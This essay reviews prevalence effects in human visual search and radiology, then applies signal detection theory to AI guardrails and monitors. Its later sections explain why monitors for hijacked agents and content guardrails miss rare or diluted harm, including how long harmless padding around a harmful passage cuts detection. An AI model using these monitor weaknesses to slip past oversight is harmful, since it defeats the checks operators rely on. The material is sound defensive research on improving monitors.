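Few laboratory studies use base rates below 1%, because a volunteer might have to search thousands of displays to see a handful of targets. Mitroff and Biggs avoided this problem in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) by using data from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players look for forbidden items in simulated X-rays of luggage. The data covered about 200 million trials, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

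The game had 78 forbidden items, and 30 of them appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players caught these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of cases. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency (adjusted R² of 0.92), so each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

In most laboratory studies, targets of any kind are rare, but in this game a player could find forbidden objects fairly regularly while almost never seeing one particular item. Real screening has both kinds of rarity. About 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, and fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one sign of it. A radiologist who has adjusted well to the overall cancer rate might therefore still often miss a rare sign.

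The game is weak evidence about why players miss rare items. A player who has seen an item only twice has had little practice recognising it, so unfamiliarity could explain some of the misses. Some rare items may also have been harder to see. The published comparison uses only hit rates, so it can't distinguish a stricter criterion from lost sensitivity.

### When rarity widens a category

In 2018 David Levari and colleagues found that rarity can make people more willing to count something as a target. They showed people dots ranging from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people became more likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. Judgments of threatening faces and unethical research proposals shifted in the same way. Levari and colleagues called this widening of a category as its examples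 become scarce "prevalence-induced concept change".

Levari and Wolfe then worked together to find out why their results disagreed. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the cause was feedback, which Levari's original dot experiment had not included. Their volunteers judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without it. In both parts, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, and that share then dropped to 10% without warning.

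Once blue dots became rare, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more dots blue when they did not. Their sensitivity stayed much the same, but their criterion moved in opposite directions in the two conditions. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, gave similar results. However, people who did the part with feedback first kept their strict standard afterwards and did not widen the category.

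A small calculation shows how feedback could have this effect. Suppose someone with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% judges 100 items. If half of the items are targets, this person answers "yes" 50 times, with eight misses and eight false alarms. If only ten are targets and the person judges exactly as before, they answer "yes" about 23 times, with fewer than two misses and about 14 false alarms.

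Lyu and colleagues propose an explanation, although they didn't measure what people were keeping track of. People who get feedback see that nearly all their errors are now false alarms, and become stricter to avoid them. People without feedback know only that their "yes" answers have halved. They can't tell whether targets have become rare or they have started missing them, so they say "yes" more often in case they are missing some.

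These tasks showed one item at a time. The conference poster *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) extended the test to visual search by asking people to find a letter T among Ls. With feedback, 106 people missed more targets when 20% of the displays contained one than when 80% did, and they gave up sooner on displays without a target. Without feedback, another 98 people showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but they made more false alarms at the lower rate. Targets are rarer than 20% in airports and hospitals, so we can't assume that the same would happen there.

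Feedback can't fully explain why people miss rare targets, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still saw misses triple. However, their volunteers didn't need feedback to know what to expect, because they were warned that targets would generally be very rare and were told on screen before every 200 displays whether the base rate would be high, medium or low.

It seems likely that people become stricter when they know targets are rare, and that feedback is one way they learn this. In the pooled data, Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger in studies with feedback after every answer than in studies with none. Feedback summaries at the end of a block made no reliable difference, but all six comparisons came from a single publication. In one experiment they cite, people matching unfamiliar faces showed the low-prevalence effect only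 with feedback, and its authors concluded that the feedback had taught people the base rate.

Screeners and radiologists seldom learn straight away whether an answer was right, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how much rarity makes people miss targets at work. However, radiologists already know that most mammograms are normal, so rarity may affect them even without feedback.

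### Screeners and radiologists

In a study published in 2013, Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners. The test was part of the screeners' final evaluation, so they had good reason to try hard. The screeners detected fewer of the threats in simulated bags when at most 5% of the bags contained one than when half did. The conditions also differed in feedback, which was full in the block with many threats and absent in the blocks with few. The screeners knew they were being tested, and they had little experience of a checkpoint where almost every bag is harmless.

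Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists in conditions closer to ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms with known outcomes, half of them with cancer, to the normal screening workload of a Boston hospital under fictitious patient details. The 14 radiologists knew about the study but not which cases belonged to it. The researchers added the cases slowly, so the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this part ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

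The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer. Their false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, but that difference could be due to chance.

The important result is the difference in miss rates between the two settings. The 30% isn't the hospital's usual miss rate. Wolfe told WBUR that the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. Some of the 50 cancers were visible on mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal.

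At least one laboratory reader found each of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic, but each case had up to six readers in the laboratory and only one in the clinic, so it had more chances of being found. Seven of the 15 were found by all six laboratory readers, which is more telling because those cancers can't have been very hard to see.

*A stricter criterion explains only part of the change in errors.* Calculated from the published rates, sensitivity (d') falls from 1.79 in the laboratory to 1.37 in the clinic, and the criterion (c) rises from −0.28 to 0.16. If the radiologists had kept their laboratory d' and only become strict enough to lower false alarms to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers rather than 30%. Early quitting could explain some of the remaining misses, because it lowers the calculated d', as lapses do. Chance could also contribute,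 since the clinic figures come from only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, each read once.

The setting changed along with the base rate, which makes the result harder to interpret. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the extra misses, because radiologists should try harder for apparently real patients than in an experiment. That seems right, but a false alarm in the clinic means calling a healthy woman back for more tests, while in the laboratory it has no consequences. In the formula for the ideal criterion, more harmful false alarms make a detector stricter in exactly the way that a lower base rate does.

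The researchers could hardly have avoided the problem. Radiologists in the clinic would have noticed at once if even 10% of cases had been cancers, and a laboratory session with a realistic share would have required them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

The radiologists also responded to rarity much less than the formula implies they should. If misses and false alarms remain as serious as before, a drop in the base rate from 50% to 1% should raise the ideal criterion by at least 2.5 at these levels of d', but theirs rose by 0.44. They were much more willing to flag a rare cancer than a detector designed to maximize accuracy would be.

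### Why one radiology laboratory found no effect

The main evidence against this effect comes from David Gur and colleagues, who in 2003 had 14 radiologists and other readers interpret chest images in sets where between 2% and 28% of cases showed a given abnormality. The readers were no less accurate in the sets with few abnormalities. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, searched more than 11,000 abstracts and found only three medical studies that had varied the base rate. Two were Gur's experiment and its later reanalysis, and the third found a clear effect in the expected direction.

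The table compares these studies with the screener and mammography experiments, and adds one in which only the readers' expectations changed.

| Readers and images | Share of cases with a target | What the readers knew | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 new screeners, simulated bags | 5% or less, and 50% | That it was a test | Hits and false alarms | Fewer hits at the low rate |
| 14 radiologists in the clinic and 6 of them in the laboratory, mammograms | About 1%, and 50% | In the clinic, that some cases were tests but not which | Misses and false alarms | 30% missed at the low rate, 12% at the high rate |
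| 14 readers, chest images | Five levels from 2% to 28% | Instructions to treat the cases as screening | Area under the ROC curve | No significant change |
| 6 readers, scans of lung arteries | 20% and 60% | Not the true share | Hit rate | 60% at the low rate, 75% at the high rate |
| 22 radiologists, chest X-rays | Always 50% | Different stated numbers of abnormalities | Area under the ROC curve | No significant change |

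Boone and colleagues complain that a maximum prevalence of 28% is well below what researchers often use. But the narrow range probably isn't the main reason for Gur's result, because by the formula for the ideal criterion, moving from 2% to 28% produces about three quarters of the shift that moving from 2% to 50% would.

The measure matters more, because the area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of a reader's confidence ratings. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. If a reader becomes more cautious and lowers every rating by the same amount, the area stays the same. Gur's result therefore shows that rarity didn't reduce the readers' ability to tell the cases apart, which agrees with the pooled data on d'. It doesn't show that they would have missed the same number of abnormalities.

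The reanalysis is harder to reconcile with the low-prevalence effect. In *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reexamined the confidence ratings and found that as abnormalities became rarer, readers became more confident that one was present. Ratings rose by similar amounts for abnormal and normal cases, so the readers had shifted towards saying "yes", as people do when a category widens.

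The readers' expectations may explain this. They were told to treat every set as screening, where disease is rare, so they had little reason to adjust their expectations to the actual base rate. If they also got no feedback, as is usual in such studies, their situation was much like that of Lyu's volunteers without feedback, and the results agree in direction. This is only a plausible explanation, because nobody has repeated the experiment both with and without feedback.

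In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues did the reverse by changing expectations while keeping the images identical. Their 22 radiologists each read the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Before a reading, most were told to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormalities, and some got no number for one of their readings. Health Imaging's *Radiology* reported no significant difference in the area under the curve. But that measure would again not show a pure shift in criterion, and even the lowest number led readers to expect far more disease than they would see in screening.

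Using identical cases in this way is a strength. Boone and colleagues also describe a mammography study with 27 readers, who caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms in routine practice than in the laboratory. The clinic and laboratory cases were different, so the laboratory ones may just have been harder, which could explain the apparent conflict with the Boston result.

The Boston study is therefore the best evidence that radiologists miss more cancers in real screening than they would in a set of cases where cancer is common. It is weaker evidence that rarity alone causes the extra misses, or that they all result from a stricter criterion for reporting cancer. Expertise doesn't seem to reduce the shift in criterion, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far it moved.

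Experts outside radiology have shown the same dependence on feedback as volunteers. Lyu and colleagues found that fingerprint examiners missed more of the rarer kind of case when they got feedback. Without feedback, the examiners neither showed this low-prevalence effect nor widened the category. Caruso and colleagues describe a later study of blood cells in which both novices and experts became stricter about identifying rare cancerous cells when they had feedback, while neither group shifted significantly without it.

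## Testing whether a model responds to base rates

People need more evidence before they report a target when they know that targets are rare, whether someone tells them or they learn it from feedback. A language model could do the same only if it has information about the rate. The prompt can state the rate, the context can contain many earlier items that are nearly all harmless, or the model may have learned in training how common harm usually is.

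### Rare harm and the precision of flags

Most guardrails classify each message in a fresh context with a fixed threshold, so a change in how common harmful messages are can't affect their classifications unless the instructions mention the rate. If harmful messages drop from one in ten to one in a thousand, the guardrail's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

Its precision does change. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. For a base rate p, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F:

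precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose a guardrail with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% screens 10,000 messages.

| Base rate | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 of 5,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The guardrail catches four in five harmful messages in every row. An operator who tracked only precision would think it had broken down.

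In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) worked out what this means for detectors that read an agent's record for signs that an outsider has taken control. In the 11 earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had a respectable area under the ROC curve, the usual measure, of 0.879. At its working threshold, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one.

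A stricter threshold could fix this, but the detector would then miss most hijacked sessions. Assuming bell curves of equal width, those two rates give a d' of about 1.6. With that d' and a 2% base rate, a threshold strict enough to make half of the alerts real would catch only about 11% of hijacked sessions.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless material. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of deliberately difficult ones. At a 2% base rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. A threefold change in the base rate would produce about the same gap.

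Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for using a language model as a monitor. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck's precision at a 2% base rate would be 32% on recorded agent runs from one benchmark and 5.4% on synthetic runs from another. With Llama 3.3 70B, it would be below 10% on both. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports a similarly sharp drop in precision at a 5% base rate when GPT-4.1 looked for hidden manipulation.

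The formula for these precision figures assumes a constant hit rate, so the figures aren't evidence of one. The assumption is safe for a detector that scores each case separately, but it may be wrong for the people who check the alerts. At a precision of 7.6%, only about one alert in 13 is a real attack. Even at a base rate of one in ten, volunteers in the 2005 tool-search experiment missed more than twice the share of targets that they missed at one in two. Reviewers could therefore miss attacks because they are rare, even if rarity has no effect on the detector.

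### A rate learned in training

We would expect tuning a guardrail for accuracy on mostly harmless text to give it a strict threshold for flagging text. That could explain why it misses a lot of harmful text in general, but not why it misses more this week than last, because what it learned changes only when someone retrains it.

A learned expectation could still vary with the type of text. If nearly all the long documents in the training data were harmless, a guardrail might have learned to require more evidence before flagging a long document. That would raise c as inputs grow, as happened in most of Chen and colleagues' guardrails, but it would not by itself explain why d' also fell in them.

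One way to estimate the category frequencies implicit in a model's predictions is to average those predictions over a representative set of texts. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) call this average the model's "implicit prior" in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. They studied models that assign a probability to each option on a list, without any training on the task. When the models sorted customer requests by purpose in one dataset, the implicit prior almost matched the true mix of categories, with at most 3.3% of the probability in the wrong categories. For hate speech, 23% to 27% was in the wrong categories.

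We therefore shouldn't assume that a model starts with a realistic estimate of how common hate speech is. But the implicit prior is an imperfect measure of that estimate, because a model that confuses the categories will also produce a distorted average. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one guardrail on the same number of examples, vary the share of harmful examples between copies, and compare their c on the same test items.

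### A rate stated in the prompt

Changing a sentence in the prompt is much easier than retraining a model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used this approach with six openly available models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. He tested each as a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and again after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries were written by a human or an AI. Some prompts included a sentence saying that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI.

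If we treat "AI" as a flag, we can score the answers with d' and c. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average. Whenever c moved, it moved towards answering "AI". The average change in d' was 0.14, in no consistent direction. Signal detection theory predicts roughly this pattern when expectations change.

In 24 of the 72 comparisons included in the average, c didn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both stated shares. A model can still respond to the sentence when c doesn't move. The post-trained Qwen3 8B hardly changed its answers, but the probabilities behind them shifted considerably. Laubrock therefore also measured the change in the odds that a model gave to "AI" over "human".

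When the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer's starting odds go from 1:4 to 4:1, so the odds for every text should rise by a factor of 16 (2.77 in natural logarithms). The table shows Laubrock's average logarithmic shifts as factors for three of the models.

| Model | Ideal factor | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 1.2 | about 42,000 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16 | 4 | 39 |
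| OLMo 3 7B Think | 16 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

On the logarithmic scale, all six base models moved only 6% to 51% as far as the ideal observer. Human observers also typically adjust too little. After post-training, every model except OLMo 3 7B Think moved too far, by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount.

The size of the overreaction depended heavily on wording. When the sentence named the human share before the AI share, the factor for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from about 42,000 to about 270. Reversing the order of the two answers in the question moved c by 0.78 on average, about two thirds as much as the stated rate did. Post-trained models also gave more extreme odds in general, so some of the overreaction isn't specific to base rates.

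Laubrock speculates that a post-trained model may treat the sentence less as background information and more as a hint about the expected answer. Consistent with this, the stated rate shifted the odds in base models by nearly the same amount for every text, as prior information should, while the shift in post-trained models varied considerably between texts.

A safety monitor might not react as strongly. Most of the models could barely do the authorship task, and several gave human texts higher odds of being AI-written than AI texts, so there was little sound evidence to offset a stated rate. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts affected c more than d' in refusals, but their prompts changed the model's priorities and did not state a rate. Until someone runs the test on a safety task, an operator who writes "attacks are very rare" in a monitor's prompt should check how that sentence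 affects the monitor's hit rate.

### A rate seen in earlier items

A prompt can also convey a rate through examples. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured whichever label was most common among the examples in its prompt, a tendency called majority-label bias (cited in Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, 2026).

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether base rates affected a small Llama model that judged whether answers to questions about videos were correct. The prompt contained four examples with "yes" or "no" verdicts. On one dataset, the model accepted 55% to 58% of answers when one or two of the examples were "yes", close to the 56.5% that human judges accepted. With three "yes" examples, it accepted 86%. In calculations from the published error counts, the response criterion, c, fell from about −0.1 to −1.1, while sensitivity, d', stayed within the range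 of the other example sets.

Examples with mostly "no" answers did not make the model less willing to answer "yes". If "yes" had meant "harmful", a prompt full of harmless examples would not have increased the model's misses. But the study used only one mostly "no" set and one mostly "yes" set, and the second also had a different mix of question types, so the asymmetry between the two sets may not hold elsewhere.

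Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) ran a test closer to content moderation in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters numbered lists of short social media posts and comments, and asked them to identify the hateful, offensive or toxic ones by number. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and between 5% and 50% of their content was harmful. They also had the models judge each sentence separately.

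The models flagged far too many sentences when they saw them one at a time. Llama-3-8B flagged 71% of the sentences in the hate speech collection, although only 38% were hateful. It caught 89% of the hateful sentences, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 60% of the harmless ones, which gives a criterion c of about −0.7. When the sentences came in lists, the share it flagged was much closer to the share that were hateful, but it caught a smaller share of the hateful ones.

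Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list gives the model a better estimate of how many sentences are harmful, but not enough evidence to tell which ones. A criterion shift would produce this result. The table shows a hypothetical detector that always has a d' of 1.5 and sets its threshold so that the number of sentences it flags equals the number that are harmful.

| Harmful sentences in the list | Sentences flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c |
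|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 37% | 3% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 25% | 63% | 12% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 23% | 0 |

This detector estimates the rate perfectly and still misses most of the harmful sentences when they are rare. The real models behaved similarly. Their hit rates rose with the harmful share, and when the share went from 25% to 50%, they also flagged a larger fraction of the harmless sentences as harmful. Hits and false alarms that rise together suggest a looser criterion. The models' precision rose too, but precision rises with the harmful share even when the detector hasn't changed.

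The comparison between single sentences and lists is weaker evidence because the form of the answer also changed. The model answered yes or no for a single sentence but had to write out every number for a list. A model that stops writing too early will flag fewer sentences, whatever its criterion.

List length is another complication. In a separate test, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, and the models found fewer of the harmful sentences. The researchers call this dilution, but adding harmless sentences both lengthens the list and makes harmful sentences rarer. Four possible lists show how to separate these two changes.

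| | 20 sentences | 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Half are harmful | 10 harmful | 100 harmful |
| 5% are harmful | 1 harmful | 10 harmful |

Going from 10 harmful sentences in 20 to 10 in 200 changes both the list's length and its harmful share, so if the hit rate falls, we can't tell which is responsible. Lists in the same column of the table differ only in harmful share, and lists in the same row differ only in length. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's main experiment allows both comparisons. Hit rates rose with the harmful share in lists of the same length, and fell as lists got longer.

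Even a difference within a column has two possible explanations. The model judges every sentence in the list, so the harmful share of the text is also the base rate of harmful items. Harmful sentences might be easier to find when there are more of them because the model responds to the higher base rate, or because they make up more of the text. For a guardrail that gives one verdict per document, the base rate is the share of documents that are harmful, which can vary separately from the share of harmful text within each document.

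Other items in a prompt can shift a model's criterion even when nobody sets out to change the base rate. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had models judge 2,000 social media comments one at a time and in random batches of 25. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of the comments one at a time and 31% in batches, while its area under the ROC curve hardly changed (0.827 and 0.835). Granite-3.3-8B also flagged far fewer in batches, but GLM-4-9B flagged the same share both ways and Qwen3-4B flagged slightly more in batches. We can't predict which models will flag fewer comments in batches.

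Assigning the comments to new random batches changed 13% to 16% of the decisions about harm, while trivial changes such as rewording the instructions changed at most 6.5%. Xie and Alanwar also edited the models' unfinished answers. Replacing either the verdicts a model had already written or the text of the neighbouring items changed later decisions. They didn't deliberately vary how many of the neighbouring items were harmful, so the study can't show whether the models responded to the base rate of harm.

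### Changing only the rate of earlier harmful items

The missing experiment would change only how many of the earlier items are harmful, keeping the final item and the total length the same. A monitor might read 100 short items, each followed by the correct verdict, and then judge one more. In one condition 50 of the first 100 items are harmful, and in the other only one is. The tester repeats this with several hundred harmful and several hundred harmless final items, and calculates d' and c for each condition.

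No published study seems to have run this test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design, with 100 earlier exchanges of which 0%, 75%, 90% or 100% contain harmful answers. But it measures whether the model's own disposition changes, not whether the model detects harm.

Replacement items must have the same number of tokens as the ones they replace. The ten or so items before the final one should be identical in both conditions, because Zhao and colleagues found that recent labels also influence a model's answers. The earlier harmful items should involve different kinds of harm from the final one. Otherwise 50 labelled examples could teach the model to recognise that kind of harm, which would raise d' for a reason unrelated to the rate. The tester should also record the probability the model gives to "harmful", because it can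 shift even if the verdicts stay the same.

With 300 harmful and 300 harmless final items, and hit and false-alarm rates near 80% and 20%, the margin of error for c would be about 0.11, small enough to detect a shift of 0.44 like the one seen in the Boston radiologists. An ideal detector with a d' of 2 that used the earlier items to estimate the base rate would shift c by 2.3 between these two conditions.

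A second version would leave out the verdicts on the earlier items. Correct verdicts are a form of feedback, and people who judged dots became less willing to call a dot the rare colour when they had feedback and more willing when they didn't. If a model does the same, c should rise in the first version as harmful items become rarer and fall in the second. If c stays level in both versions, the rate of earlier harmful items can't explain what that monitor misses in long records, and the tester should look at dilution and training instead.

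## Testing for dilution and for training on short text

Harmless text may also hide harm by outweighing it, whatever the model has learned about how common harm is. This could happen through attention, the process by which a language model combines information from different tokens.

### How added text takes attention away

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. Each layer has many small units called attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. To update a token, a head gives a score, s, to that token and each one before it, depending on how relevant it seems. It then converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

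weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / [e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)]

The head uses these weights to average the information from all n tokens. The weights share a denominator, the sum of all the numerators, so they add up to one. This keeps the head's output on the same scale for texts of any length, but it also means every added token takes some weight from the others. A guardrail's verdict comes from the calculation at the final token, so it matters how much of that token's attention goes to the harmful passage.

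If the passage has 100 tokens and an attention head gives each one 20 times the weight of a harmless token, the passage gets as much total weight as 2,000 harmless tokens.

| Harmless tokens | Passage's share of attention |
|---|---|
| 300 | 2,000/2,300, or 87% |
| 2,000 | 2,000/4,000, or 50% |
| 40,000 | 2,000/42,000, or about 5% |

The passage and its scores are identical in all three rows. Only the denominator has grown.

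A weight ratio of 20 requires a difference of about 3 between the scores, which is plausible for a real model. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2B about 4,000 tokens of computer code and found an average difference of 5.7 between a head's highest and lowest scores. That difference would give each harmful token about 300 times the weight of a harmless one, so the passage would still get 43% of the attention among 40,000 harmless tokens. A larger difference therefore offsets more padding, but only up to a point. Veličković and colleagues proved that in any standard model with softmax attention, the weight on each individual token must approach zero as the text grows.

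*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes an alternative to softmax that can avoid dilution, because its attention weights don't have to spread out as the text grows.

Less attention to a token also doesn't always mean that its information is lost. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can learn to cancel the contribution of irrelevant tokens, so that its output hardly changes. *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023) notes that the important tokens may still have the most weight, so the model could still use them. The arithmetic shows that dilution could cause misses, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

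### Filling the text with copies of the passage

Chen and colleagues ran such an experiment in the LongGuard study. They compared their usual inputs, where harmless text surrounds one harmful passage, with inputs of the same length made entirely of copies of that passage. The copies keep the harmful share at 100%, so any fall in detection must have a cause other than dilution. The table gives the average hit rates of the 13 guardrails, using strict mode for those that have one.

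| What fills the rest of the input | 256 words | 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 76% | 25% | 51 points |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85% | 68% | 18 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution causes most of the loss and that length itself causes a smaller part.

That conclusion is probably right for these guardrails, but the experiment doesn't establish how large each part is. A 100-word passage fits into the longest input more than 300 times, and the guardrail could detect any of those copies. If it had a 1% chance of detecting each one, and these chances were independent, it would flag 96% of the inputs. The chances aren't really independent, because the copies are identical. Still, length could make a single passage much harder to detect while having little effect on the results of this test, so the 18 points may understate the effect of length.

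They could also overstate it. Hundreds of repetitions are unlike anything a guardrail normally reads, and could confuse it for reasons unrelated to length. The researchers used only harmful passages in this test, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate. A guardrail that flagged all repetitive text would do well without recognising the harm.

Chen and colleagues also grouped the inputs with harmless padding by how much of the text was harmful. For users' requests, the hit rate was 74% when the harmful passage made up at least half of the text and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%. For models' responses, the hit rate fell from 84% to 34%. These results fit dilution, but the inputs with the smallest harmful shares were also the longest, so training on short text could also explain them.

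### From attention to the verdict

If dilution is responsible, adding harmless text should reduce attention to the passage, which should weaken the guardrail's preference for "unsafe" and eventually change its verdict. Chen and colleagues measured each step in six of the guardrails.

The share of the final token's attention that went to the passage, averaged over all heads and layers, fell by a factor of 3 to 5 from the shortest inputs to the longest. Most of the lost attention went to the harmless text. In the inputs made of copies, attention to harmful text was higher at the longest length than at the shortest.

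In the illustration above, attention to the passage fell 18-fold for a similar increase in harmless text. Real attention heads are probably less affected on average because they differ so much from one another. Depending on the guardrail, 5% of the heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention to the passage.

The margin is a model's score for answering "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", and the model flags the text when the margin is positive. As harmless text grew, the average margin shrank in all six guardrails measured this way, and in several of them the margins for many harmful passages fell below zero. With copies, the average margin stayed level or rose slightly in most of the six. The 18-point fall in the copies test may therefore come largely from the other seven guardrails, including WildGuard, which gave many unreadable verdicts.

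Attention, margin and hit rate might still fall together only because each depends on length. To check, the researchers calculated partial correlations, which show how closely two quantities move together after removing the effect of a third, here length. These were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and hit rate, and 0.56 between attention and hit rate.

The 0.83 correlation is not very informative, because the margin determines the verdict. The other two correlations are more useful, but they rest on 48 data points from only six guardrails, each tested at eight lengths. A better-trained guardrail might both attend more to harmful text and detect more of it, without one causing the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations fit their explanation but don't prove causation.

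A better test is to change the guardrails' attention directly. In texts of at least 8,192 words, the researchers restricted what the guardrails could attend to, but left attention to the fixed instructions unrestricted.

| Text the guardrail could attend to | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| All of it | 48% |
| Only the harmful passage | 70% |
| The same amount of random harmless text | 24% |

Hiding the harmless text recovered 22 points, but keeping an equally small amount of the wrong text made detection worse. The benefit therefore depended on keeping the harmful passage, not just on shortening the text.

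But the last row is odd, because a guardrail that can't attend to the harmful passage should flag almost nothing. Other guardrails had already passed all the harmless text. Either some information about the passage still reached the guardrail, or hiding most of a text makes these guardrails more likely to flag it. In the second case, some of the 70% would have been flagged because text was hidden, not because the guardrail detected harm. Running the same test with harmless passages would distinguish between these explanations.

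The researchers also multiplied the final token's attention to the passage in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured harmful passages over harmless text. Multiplying it by 2, 4 and 8 raised the hit rate by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. Making the same changes to randomly chosen heads lowered the rate by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

This is good evidence that those heads contribute to detection, but the gains are small. By the arithmetic above, multiplying by 8 raises a 5% share to about 30%, yet the guardrails recovered far less than they did when the harmless text was hidden from every head. Much of the loss must therefore occur elsewhere in the model. Chen and colleagues base two remedies on these findings, splitting the text into chunks and sharpening the attention of the selected heads.

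### Checks that developers trained on short text

Softmax attention can't be the whole explanation, because guardrails that use it vary so much in how well they handle long text. Xu found similar variation among seven language models that monitored agents' records of 2 to 64 turns and had enough information to judge them. Average accuracy fell smoothly as the records got longer, but no individual model's accuracy did. Two models lost up to 39 points, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9.

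A second explanation is that developers train and test these checks on short texts. Across the 17 benchmarks that supplied LongGuard's passages, average prompt or response lengths range from 8 to 272 words. A guardrail trained on similar material has not been trained to find one harmful paragraph in a book.

Chen and colleagues compared each of the six guardrails with the general model that developers had built it from. The same heads tended to attend to harmful passages before and after guardrail training, so the training had mainly strengthened existing behaviour. In five of the six pairs, attention to the passage fell more steeply with length in the guardrail than in the general model, but was still higher in the guardrail at the longest length. We would expect this if the training had improved detection mostly at the lengths it covered.

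The clearest test of the training explanation is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). It studied activation probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal numbers instead of its text. These probes used the internal numbers of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes, and chose the flagging thresholds, without any long inputs. They then inserted harmful requests into long inputs of computer code, up to about a million tokens.

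| How the probe combines the tokens | Trained on long inputs? | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by attention | No | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Average weighted by attention | Yes | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens | No | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |

The first two probes have the same design, with softmax weights that add up to one. Training on long inputs cut the misses from 88% to 1%, so dilution doesn't have to cause misses, even at this length. But the third probe did nearly as well without training on long inputs, because it scores each small stretch of text separately, so harmless tokens elsewhere can't dilute the score.

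This probe therefore failed so badly only because dilution and short training acted together, although they are often presented as rival explanations. The way it combined tokens allowed dilution, and its training had never required it to compensate. A simple probe that gave every token equal weight missed 99% of the long attacks, as we would expect when dilution is strongest.

Judging a text by its worst part avoids dilution but can cause false alarms, because among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, one is likely to get a high score by chance. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

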